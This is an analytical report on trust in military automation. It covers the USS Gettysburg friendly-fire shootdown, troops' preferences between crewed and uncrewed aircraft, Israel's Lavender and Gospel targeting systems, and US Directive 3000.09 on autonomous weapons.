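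Accounts of the cease-fire differ. In The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), aircrew say the Truman's captain ordered all ships to abort their missiles as soon as he heard what had happened. The investigators criticised a different officer, the battle watch captain, so both accounts may be right. The Washington Times reports that the second missile deactivated before impact, which would fit an abort order, but the jet's crew described only the missile's motor burning out.

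### Little time together

A shortage of refuelling ships on the East Coast cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," a group official told investigators.

The two ships then deployed together but spent nearly 60% of their time under way apart. The investigation's other figures are more worrying. Over the first three months, Gettysburg was with the group on only 23% of the days when the carrier's aircraft were flying. In the 45 days before the shootdown, it was with the group for seven days, about 15% of the time. The 23% figure probably matters most, because a radar team learns to recognise returning jets by watching them.

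Helping to plan the strike could have made up for some of this, but Gettysburg took no part. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team at the rehearsal. The cruiser had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters, the zones where fighters and ships' missiles could both engage, and the ranges at which one would hand over to the other. Air Force Times also reports that the officer responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved the air-defence brief and that it did not reach every unit.

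Responsibility for air defence was also split between an officer on the Truman, who controlled the defensive fighters, and Gettysburg, which handled missile defence. This arrangement can work if the two staffs know each other's habits and share a plan, but these two largely did not.

### Equipment, communication and command

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. This misplaced trust differed from that in the Patriot cases of 2003, when crews believed a system that labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Gettysburg's equipment labelled the jets "unknown", but the crew put too much trust in the lack of a friendly signal and decided that the jets were missiles.

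The ship's missile system also had an automatic safeguard. According to Eyer, it queries a target's IFF before firing and will not shoot if it receives a valid encrypted reply. But this check depended on the same IFF that was failing. A crew that knew about the safeguard but not the fault could have been more confident than one with no safeguard, because the system's failure to block a shot would have looked like confirmation that the target was not friendly.

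The Aviationist's 2025 article says no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but also describes the IFF malfunction. TWZ quotes the investigators as counting the "deficient condition" of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, so the equipment clearly contributed.

Better communication would probably have helped more than greater scepticism about the equipment. If the operators had known that IFF was faulty but believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, an unknown contact heading for the carrier would still have looked like a missile. Even with IFF completely broken, operators who knew which aircraft were due back and when could have asked the carrier about the contacts. Its controllers were already talking to the first jet. The crew trusted IFF partly because nobody had told the new watch about the fault.

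The investigators mostly blamed the captain's judgement. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him, and found that he could have understood and mitigated the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency. They also found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, accepted some responsibility, saying that he had failed to assess the total risk of sending the group into combat with its equipment and training in that state.

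### The captain's side

Captain Justin Hodges told investigators that he was "surprised" when the group reassigned strike jets to air defence that night, and that he had raised concerns with his superiors. This is some evidence that he saw the danger of changing the plan. It also weakens his case, because he knew that more jets than planned were defending the group and so had a particular reason to check that they had all landed.

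Eyer makes the fuller case against blaming the captain alone. He accepts that much of the fault lay with the cruiser's crew, who might have prevented the shootdown by following the ship's own procedures. But he writes that the Navy rushed out the software connecting IFF to the rest of the combat system and did not tell the crew about its serious faults. These faults delayed or blocked three kinds of message that could have identified the jet: encrypted IFF replies, positions from Link 16 and reports from the electronic-warfare operators. He also says that the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back, so it certified Gettysburg for deployment after a training performance that would once have been judged a failure.

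The Navy later confirmed part of this. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. They did not say whether anyone had known about the IFF problem beforehand and failed to tell the ship, which is Eyer's more serious allegation. If he is right, otherwise better-informed operators would still have lacked the most important warning.

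*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Hodges had finished his tour. Some outlets wrote that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, but the Navy also uses that word for an ordinary handover. The Navy says that it held people accountable but won't say whom or how. Aircrew were upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability and of action to prevent another shootdown, and investigators said this was why their accounts ended up on social media. According to Shukla, the group flew much less after the shootdown and tightened its missile-defence procedures. Pilots have to trust the ships they fly past, and the Navy's silence about blame probably did not help restore that trust.

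### Losses in the war with Iran

The United States has lost at least four more aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Three were F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait on 2 March, local time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

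"Air defences" could mean a missile battery on the ground or a fighter. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports an interview on Iranian state television in which pilots said that their raid on an American base had confused a Kuwaiti fighter into firing. They had an obvious interest in claiming credit and may not have been able to see who fired. The difference matters for lessons about automation because a missile battery would raise the same questions about IFF and shared air pictures as the Patriot shootdowns, while a fighter pilot may have had a chance to look at the target. CENTCOM's statement does not settle which it was, and there is no basis yet for attributing the losses to automation.

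The fourth aircraft was an F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December, following Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. Its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). CENTCOM has not named the weapon or the type of aircraft that fired it. Before its statement, investigators' leading theory was that a second F-16 was responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026).

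The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new phrase poorly describes what happened on Gettysburg, where the missiles headed for the contacts the crew had chosen and the mistake was in identifying them. In the F-16 case, the full investigation is still under way. Until it establishes what the other pilot saw on the displays, whether IFF and Link 16 were working, and whether a controller had approved the shot, no one can say how far trust in equipment contributed.

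## Ground controllers and uncrewed aircraft

Friendly fire also threatens soldiers on the ground. When an aircraft attacks an enemy close to friendly troops, a small error can kill the people the attack was meant to help. The US military calls these attacks close air support and relies on specially trained joint terminal attack controllers to direct them. According to War on the Rocks, these controllers work at the forward edge of the battlefield. They tell the pilot where the target and the friendly troops are, and decide whether to clear the pilot to release a weapon.

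Controllers often know the pilot only as a voice on the radio. They can't see what the pilot sees, and may have only a few exchanges to judge whether the pilot has understood them. If they judge wrongly, a bomb may land on their own unit.

The aircraft overhead may be a Predator or a Reaper, which has nobody on board. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground station, sometimes on another continent, and talk to the controller much as other aircrew do. A controller who distrusts a Reaper may therefore distrust its crew, its cameras, its communications or the aircraft itself. The crew decides when the aircraft acts, whereas Auto-GCAS activates automatically, so trusting a Reaper largely means trusting people who work through a partly automated machine.

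### What controllers preferred

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed and interviewed controllers from 2014 to early 2015. *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) reports about 500 surveys and interviews across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, while *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports about 450. The sample also included joint fires observers, who help controllers find targets but may not clear an aircraft to attack. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants refer them to other people they know.

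Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to aircrew, ground troops, civilians and the mission. When the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes this figure from the researchers' 2017 article in Foreign Affairs, *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones*. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes the same article as finding that 63% preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk.

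The difference between these figures is hard to reconcile with the researchers' main explanation, that troops want a pilot who shares their danger. If they do, putting the aircrew in more danger should not have made a crewed aircraft less popular. Some respondents may have wanted to spare the aircrew, or expected a pilot under fire to be less useful. The scenarios may also have differed in other ways, so the danger to aircrew may not explain the whole difference.

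### Shared danger and the pilot's job

Controllers told Schneider and Macdonald that they wanted a "warm fuzzy", a feeling of confidence in the pilot, and a pilot with "skin in the game", flying low enough to be in danger. Some described drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers whose distance from the battlefield had cut their emotional connection to the troops. These remarks reflect an ideal of the warrior as someone who accepts the same danger as their comrades, which a remote crew could fail to meet even if it did everything well.

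Shared danger may also be evidence that a pilot cares what happens on the ground. But Askonas and Howard, who served as a controller in Iraq, point out that danger can stop aircrew from coming to help. One controller in the original study said that if aircrew "are afraid, they won't come". A remote crew can ignore danger to the aircraft because losing it would not kill them. Askonas and Howard also report that drone crews suffer post-traumatic stress and depression at rates equal to or higher than those of other pilots, which conflicts with the picture of them as detached gamers. Rauch and Ansari use the term "distanciated intimacy" for the way drone work combines physical distance with close involvement.

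The survey's written comments suggest that controllers cared about more than whether someone was in the cockpit. More than 100 comments named a particular aircraft unprompted. Of these, 48% named the A-10, an attack aircraft designed to support ground troops, and 13% named the AC-130, a gunship that also specialises in this work. The F-16 accounted for 9% and the F-15 for 1%. Both the F-15 and the A-10 carry a pilot, so controllers must have been judging something else as well. One told the researchers that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform", but wanted that person to have trained only for close air support. The comments came from people who felt strongly enough to write them, so the percentages do not describe controllers in general. Still, the comments suggest that some of what looked like distrust of drones was a preference for crews whose service had made ground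 support their main job.

Drones also had a practical disadvantage. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepts that their crews looked at the battlefield through a "soda straw", with sharp video of a small area but without the wider view from a cockpit. Schneider and Macdonald tried to set aside differences between aircraft by asking controllers whether they would prefer ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot aboard. Controllers chose the single crewed aircraft. But a remotely piloted A-10 might still give its crew a soda-straw view, so a controller could choose the crewed one for that reason rather than because of shared danger.

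### Experience and personal contact

Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a mission, and trust as the willingness to use one. Their "trust" is close to what Lee and See call an intention to rely. The survey question measured something narrower than this willingness, because a controller who prefers a crewed aircraft may still be willing to use a Reaper when no other aircraft is available.

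Askonas and Howard thought the preference came mostly from unfamiliarity. They compared the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would rather have ten horseless carriages or one horse. The survey only weakly supported this explanation. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from those who had not. On average, 20% of the attacks respondents had directed involved uncrewed aircraft. Respondents above this average were slightly more favourable to drones, but if experience had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time.

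Personal contact produced a larger difference. Controllers had met the crew face to face beforehand in 12% of cases with crewed aircraft and 6% with uncrewed ones, and had spoken to them by telephone in 30% and 13%. Among respondents with more than average contact with remote crews, the share who preferred drones or had no preference doubled, but that difference also fell short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.11).

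Experience and contact may still make a difference. Few respondents had much of either, so any effect would have been hard to detect. For security reasons, the researchers also didn't ask who belonged to special operations units, whose controllers had worked with drones most. But even if contact doubled the share of controllers open to drones, say from 10% to 20%, four in five would still prefer a crewed aircraft. Controllers who already liked drones may also have sought out drone crews, so contact could be a result of trust as well as a cause.

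### The drone crews' reply

Most of Anderson's eight co-authors had flown Predators, Reapers or the Army's similar Gray Eagle. They argued that the fight against Islamic State had made the survey outdated by the time its results appeared. The battles in Sirte, Libya, and Manbij, Syria, both took place in 2016, after the survey had closed. In Sirte, over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to pose a significant risk of injury, and some were within 25 metres. In Manbij, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes.

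These numbers show that ground forces relied on drones when their lives depended on it, but they don't establish that controllers had come to prefer them. Commanders decide which aircraft to send, and a controller under fire may take whichever arrives first. A Hellfire also has a much smaller warhead than the bombs most fighters carry, so troops who need to hit someone in the next alley may choose a Hellfire because a fighter's bomb would kill them too. Anderson and colleagues also argue that professionals match the weapon to the task.

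Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the Middle East but carried out only about 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. This gap probably reflects how much time the drones spent watching, though it could also mean that controllers still preferred fighters to do the shooting. The drones had helped with 81% of the strikes in some way, often by finding the target.

Askonas and Howard also cite the safety record. In Iraq and Afghanistan, they found one documented case of an American drone hitting US troops, compared with dozens of cases involving crewed aircraft. They acknowledge that there were more crewed aircraft, so nobody can say which type was safer without knowing how many strikes each made close to troops. They suggest that remote flying allows more people to check a strike, but at least four groups had approved the drone strike that hit US troops.

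Anderson and colleagues' objections to the survey's design are partly convincing. The survey included fires observers, which makes it a poor guide to what controllers choose, though observers' trust matters too because they may be just as close to the explosion. Macdonald and Schneider chose controllers partly because their careers did not depend on either kind of aircraft, but Anderson and colleagues say that about half of the Marines who do this work are aircrew from crewed aircraft. Snowball sampling tends to recruit friends who think alike, and the researchers used a statistical test that assumes a random sample. These flaws make the exact percentages unreliable, but they would have to be severe to turn an even split into a preference of almost 90%, particularly as the researchers visited bases across the country.

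In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call the evidence for a trust gap "contested". Horowitz shared a research grant with Schneider, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*, so he was not a hostile critic. The survey is reasonable evidence that many controllers and observers preferred crewed aircraft in 2014 and 2015, but much weaker evidence of why. The later battles make it likely that attitudes improved. Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat the survey with instructors from across the controller community, which would have tested this directly, but no repeat appears to have been published.

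### What each service buys

Controllers can gain experience only with aircraft that a service has bought. Askonas and Howard noted in 2018 that the Marines had no armed drones of their own, so Marine controllers rarely trained with drone crews. Schneider and Macdonald's book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) examines why the services bought some uncrewed weapons and not others. At the book's launch, recorded by the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the main reason was service identity, meaning how each service sees itself and its part in future wars.

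The book also describes two influential beliefs. One is that the right technology can revolutionise warfare, an idea that Andrew Marshall spread from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The other is that the American public will not support a war in which many Americans die. Officers drew this lesson from Vietnam, and drones seemed to offer a way to fight without such losses. Schneider said she had learned it as a young officer but later discovered research showing that Americans tolerate casualties better when they believe in a war and expect to win.

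The Air Force bought more uncrewed aircraft than any other service, although it was run by fighter pilots. Fighter generals led the effort, including John Jumper, who was deeply affected by the loss of an American fighter over Bosnia and the difficult rescue of its pilot. But the Air Force favoured expensive drones that did jobs it already valued. The Navy was the most resistant, and its plan for an armed drone on aircraft carriers became a plan for a refuelling aircraft. Schneider thought the Marines were the most open to new kinds of drone, although they depend on the Navy for money.

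Institutional priorities may have affected controllers' trust through the crews' training. Anderson and colleagues report that from 2001 Predator crews received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews did. They blame staff shortages during the fleet's rapid growth and accept that poor training could have harmed performance. If it did, some controllers' wariness in 2014 was well calibrated, and the remedy would have been to train the crews properly, whether or not they flew aboard the aircraft.

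Service identity is a persuasive explanation, but it is flexible enough to explain both the Air Force's decision to buy drones and the Navy's decision not to. At the launch of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in March 2025, the moderator pointed out that the United States had not adopted a cheap long-range attack drone like Iran's Shahed-136. In 2026 American forces fired an improved version of an Iranian design at Iran (Őzkan, *The Shahed Lesson*). The book allows for this, because it treats war as the main force pushing services beyond their usual preferences. Coventry's (2026) review notes that the book describes services moving from belief to investment and then to adoption. Soldiers' trust may take longer still, and weapons aimed at distant targets give ground troops little reason to develop it.

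### Ukraine and the controller's own drone

Both sides in Ukraine use small drones all along the front, but this does not show that soldiers prefer them to crewed aircraft. Vertex explains that air defences have made it very risky to fly crewed aircraft across the front line. A Ukrainian platoon may therefore ask for a drone because it trusts it completely or because it has no alternative. Small Wars Journal adds that American-made drones performed poorly in Ukraine and that the conditions behind Ukraine's success may not apply to US forces.

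The war in Ukraine has changed who flies the aircraft, however. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Eric Sanderson, an Air Force officer from the controllers' own field, and Aaron Hinton write that a soldier can learn to guide a small armed drone in a few weeks and launch it from within a ground unit. The operator may then share the unit's danger and know the people who need help. Researchers could therefore test Schneider and Macdonald's explanation better by asking troops to rate identical drones, some flown by members of their own unit and others by strangers far away. If troops trusted their own unit's drones more even when both groups performed equally well, shared danger or personal acquaintance would be a likely reason. No survey of American controllers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included a similar comparison.

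Sanderson and Hinton expect controllers to keep working with crewed jets, because a small drone's warhead is closer to a mortar round than to a 500-pound bomb. The Air Force has bought controllers a quadcopter that can carry a laser to guide a jet's bombs. The controller can stay hidden while the drone marks the target, and no longer depends entirely on the pilot's view of the ground.

They also propose an AI assistant that would listen to the controller's radio, follow the map and check each planned strike. In their example, a controller requests a 500-pound bomb, and the assistant warns that a protected building is only 250 metres from the target. It suggests a smaller bomb, and the controller agrees. To limit errors, the language model would pass calculations to conventional software. The assistant could prevent serious mistakes, but a controller who had seen it catch many might take the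 absence of a warning as approval, just as the crew of the Gettysburg could have been reassured when a missile system did not block a shot. A later version would draft the whole attack plan for the controller to review. The controller would then be trusting a machine's judgement, which the survey of 2014 and 2015 did not cover.

In October 2023, Army officer Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, as he reports in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer rated nine descriptions of AI-enabled weapons whose features varied at random. They trusted a weapon more if people supervised it, if it rarely misidentified targets and if its use complied with international law. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. A month later, nearly 500 officer cadets gave higher ratings and were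 more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it helped the mission. Lushenko attributes the difference to generation, but the cadets also had less experience of being responsible for other people's lives. Neither group represents the whole military, and both rated descriptions rather than weapons they had used.

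## Israeli approval rules for machine-generated targets

The AI assistant proposed for American ground controllers would check a strike that someone had already requested. In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used software at an earlier stage, when intelligence officers are looking for people and places to attack. A targeting decision aid combines data such as intercepted calls, phone locations and satellite images, and suggests what an analyst should examine. People must still accept the suggestion, plan a strike and order it, so the aid's influence depends on how much checking the organisation requires of them.

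Most of the reporting concerns two systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. Gospel suggests physical targets such as buildings and, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), bridges, tunnels and power installations, while Lavender concerns people. The IDF accepts this division but denies that Lavender is a list of targets.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a much larger population that nobody has sorted into militants and civilians. It scores everyone from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resemble those of the confirmed militants. The military sets a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, for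 instance, would add people to the list without any new intelligence about them.

### What officers told +972

The main account of how officers used Lavender is Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, after an officer had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever their rank. This expanded the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

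About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate, and the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. Abraham attributes this account to "sources" without saying how many. A senior officer he calls B. separately gave the 90% figure. Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, which B. described as its peak.

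Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds per name. He said he spent that time making sure the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks. Other sources (Abraham does not say how many) agreed that this was the only check on the identity of a supposed junior militant before a strike on his home. An officer still had to consider how many civilians the strike might kill, but two sources said that in the first weeks the army had set a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for junior militants, up to 15 according to one and up to 20 according to the other.

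### The military's reply

The IDF disputes almost all of this. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

The IDF (2024) gave its fullest account that June, in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, and updated it in October 2026. According to the IDF, a standing procedure that binds all its intelligence officers requires a trained human analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. When Gospel suggests an object, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion and any other relevant information. A person's presence in Lavender cannot be the only reason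 for treating them as a target. The IDF adds that this applies however accurate the tools are, so under its rules a good result from a sample could not have excused officers from checking.

An operational commander, not an intelligence analyst, then decides whether to strike. For each attack, the commander has to consider legal and humanitarian questions and weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* a further IDF denial that binding directives had ever automatically approved strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians. The IDF also maintains that the tools reduce mistakes, because analysts see more of the relevant information.

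The IDF denies that software chooses targets by itself, and the officers also described a person approving each name. The two accounts differ on what that person had to examine. They could both be partly true if the written procedure required an independent examination but commanders told officers in the first weeks that they could skip it. The IDF's statements describe what its directives require, and are much weaker evidence of what officers did in practice.

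The military's broader claim that it has no system for predicting who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He may have meant a system other than Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions. But the system he described did predict who was a militant, and he had no reason to invent it.

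The military's tone has also changed. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military as saying that AI was helping to select many targets in real time. A month earlier, the military had advertised Gospel's part in hitting 12,000 targets. The promotional account may have exaggerated what the software did, and the later account may understate it.

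### Disputes over checking and training

Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people for *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Two said the military originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

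This supports the accounts of the officers who spoke to +972, though anonymous sources may have talked to both publications. But vetting a suggestion from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, so the 20 seconds B. described cannot have been normal everywhere.

Israeli intelligence officers were arguing about AI well before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book that called people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, though it left the decision to attack to humans. Under Sariel and others, the unit cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, according to three of Dwoskin's interviewees. Some officers thought this had gone too far. One audit found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon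 to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit.

Senior commanders also received intelligence reports that did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told Dwoskin. A commander who distrusted the algorithms would not have known which findings to doubt. An analyst could open a finding to see its basis, but the official was not sure that even the people preparing the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm. Some of these critics had left senior posts and may have wanted to blame Sariel's reforms for the failure to foresee the October attack, but their complaint about unlabelled reports is specific enough that an inquiry with access to the reports could easily check it.

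*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The directors had already used some of the testimony in their earlier reports, so the film adds less independent support than 24 new interviews would. On 11 September 2026 the IDF objected that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military. Two weeks later, a military official told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had worked in the first, which assumes that they did serve.

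The objection is still reasonable, since an analyst who passes on a name may never learn that someone later rejected it. But its strength depends on what the later stages check. If planners and commanders consider the building, the bomb and the neighbours but accept the analyst's word about who the man is, six more stages will not correct a mistaken identity. The IDF says that other professionals receive the intelligence for analysis, but does not say whether they investigate the identification again.

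Official findings have so far done little to establish how officers used Lavender. The IDF told Ben Kimon's outlet, ynet, that its assessments of strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, but its statement included no results about Lavender. South Africa, in its genocide case against Israel at The Hague, has raised the possibility that software made crucial targeting decisions. A UN commission has described Israel's campaign as genocide, which the IDF rejects, but that charge covers far more than the approval of targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military was using its digital tools, or how much it combined them with other intelligence.

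### A 10% error rate across 37,000 names

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. This figure does not measure deaths, because the military did not necessarily strike everyone on the list. It also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly.

The figure is only an estimate because it comes from a sample. If intelligence staff checked 400 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7% to 13%, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people. The figure also depends on what they counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as testing "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the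 sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

A larger problem is that the threshold changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. If 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are misidentified, the list contains 2,000 errors. If lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people who look less like known militants, and 30% of them are misidentified, that adds 5,100 errors. The error rate for the whole list would then be 19%, but an officer who remembers the sample check would still think it was 10%.

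Checking that the target was male would have caught few of these errors because, according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

### Permission, pressure and trust

The officers had different views of Lavender. B. said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another source said that even without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". A third defended the lists, arguing that junior militants were not worth an officer's time, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong people.

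Only B. clearly expressed trust in the machine. The third man's trust may have been perfectly calibrated, since he expected errors and accepted that other people would suffer for them. Training him to understand Lavender's limits would not have changed what he did. The definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable also fits these officers poorly, because an officer who trusts Lavender too much is in no physical danger. His only risk would be punishment by the organisation for a wrongful strike, and one source said that the army treated mistakes "statistically".

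An officer who is permitted, rather than ordered, to skip a check can still look at the evidence if he has doubts and enough time. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the military's target centre. If they had shared 37,000 names equally, each would have had about 123. Checking those names would have taken each soldier 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name, about six hours at three minutes a name, and 617 hours, or 51 twelve-hour shifts, at five hours a name. A commander who wanted the whole list quickly would not have needed to forbid careful checking, because the deadline would have left no time for it. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's decision about who was a militant essentially as an order, which would leave a doubtful officer even less freedom.

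B. described constant pressure from above, with people shouting for more targets, but did not mention a fixed quota. The demand may have begun at the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" When told that the army did not have that many approved, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets". Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army could approve. The exchange is evidence of impatience, but it doesn't show that this impatience led anyone to loosen the rules for Lavender.

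The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, 35 days into the war. AI may not have found most of them. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, had said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day once the military activated it, whereas the military had previously produced 50 a year. At that rate, Gospel would have supplied 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. Either the software had become much faster or most of the targets came from elsewhere, including the bank of targets Israel had built up before the war.

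RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. If the army did tell officers that they need not check, automation bias is the least needed of the three to explain the hurried reviews.

But B. also said that officers made checks at first and stopped after seeing that the system was usually right, which fits Lee and See's loop between experience and trust. It is unclear how much of the change came from that experience and how much from the army's permission. The evidence for that permission is anonymous testimony, which the IDF denies. Nobody has published the authorisation, the sample check or any measurement of the officers' trust.

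Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, could help distinguish between the two explanations. If review times fell sharply on the day of the reported authorisation, permission would be the more likely cause. A gradual decline over the preceding days would suggest growing trust or exhaustion. The rejection rate would also show whether the reviews were catching mistakes. If one name in ten was wrong, officers who rejected only one in a hundred would have missed at least nine in ten errors.

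## Written policy on autonomy and AI

The IDF's written procedure required an independent check of every target, but some of its officers say they had permission to skip it. American policy on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way, because it affects trust only through what commanders, instructors and engineers do about it. The main text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies to all the American services and covers a weapon from design to combat.

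The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can interrupt. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode.

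The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly to clarify the approval process, and imposed no major new limits. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

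### What the directive requires

| Requirement | What the directive asks for | How it could affect trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Makes people answerable for decisions, which gives them a reason to check the machine if they have time |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, with more tests after changes | Supplies evidence of when the weapon works, if crews hear the results |
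| Interface | Displays that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status | Lets operators learn from watching the weapon |
| Training | Certified training that covers the weapon's capabilities and limitations | Forms expectations before operators first use the weapon |
| Switching on and off | Clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | Lets operators stop relying on one function and keep the others |

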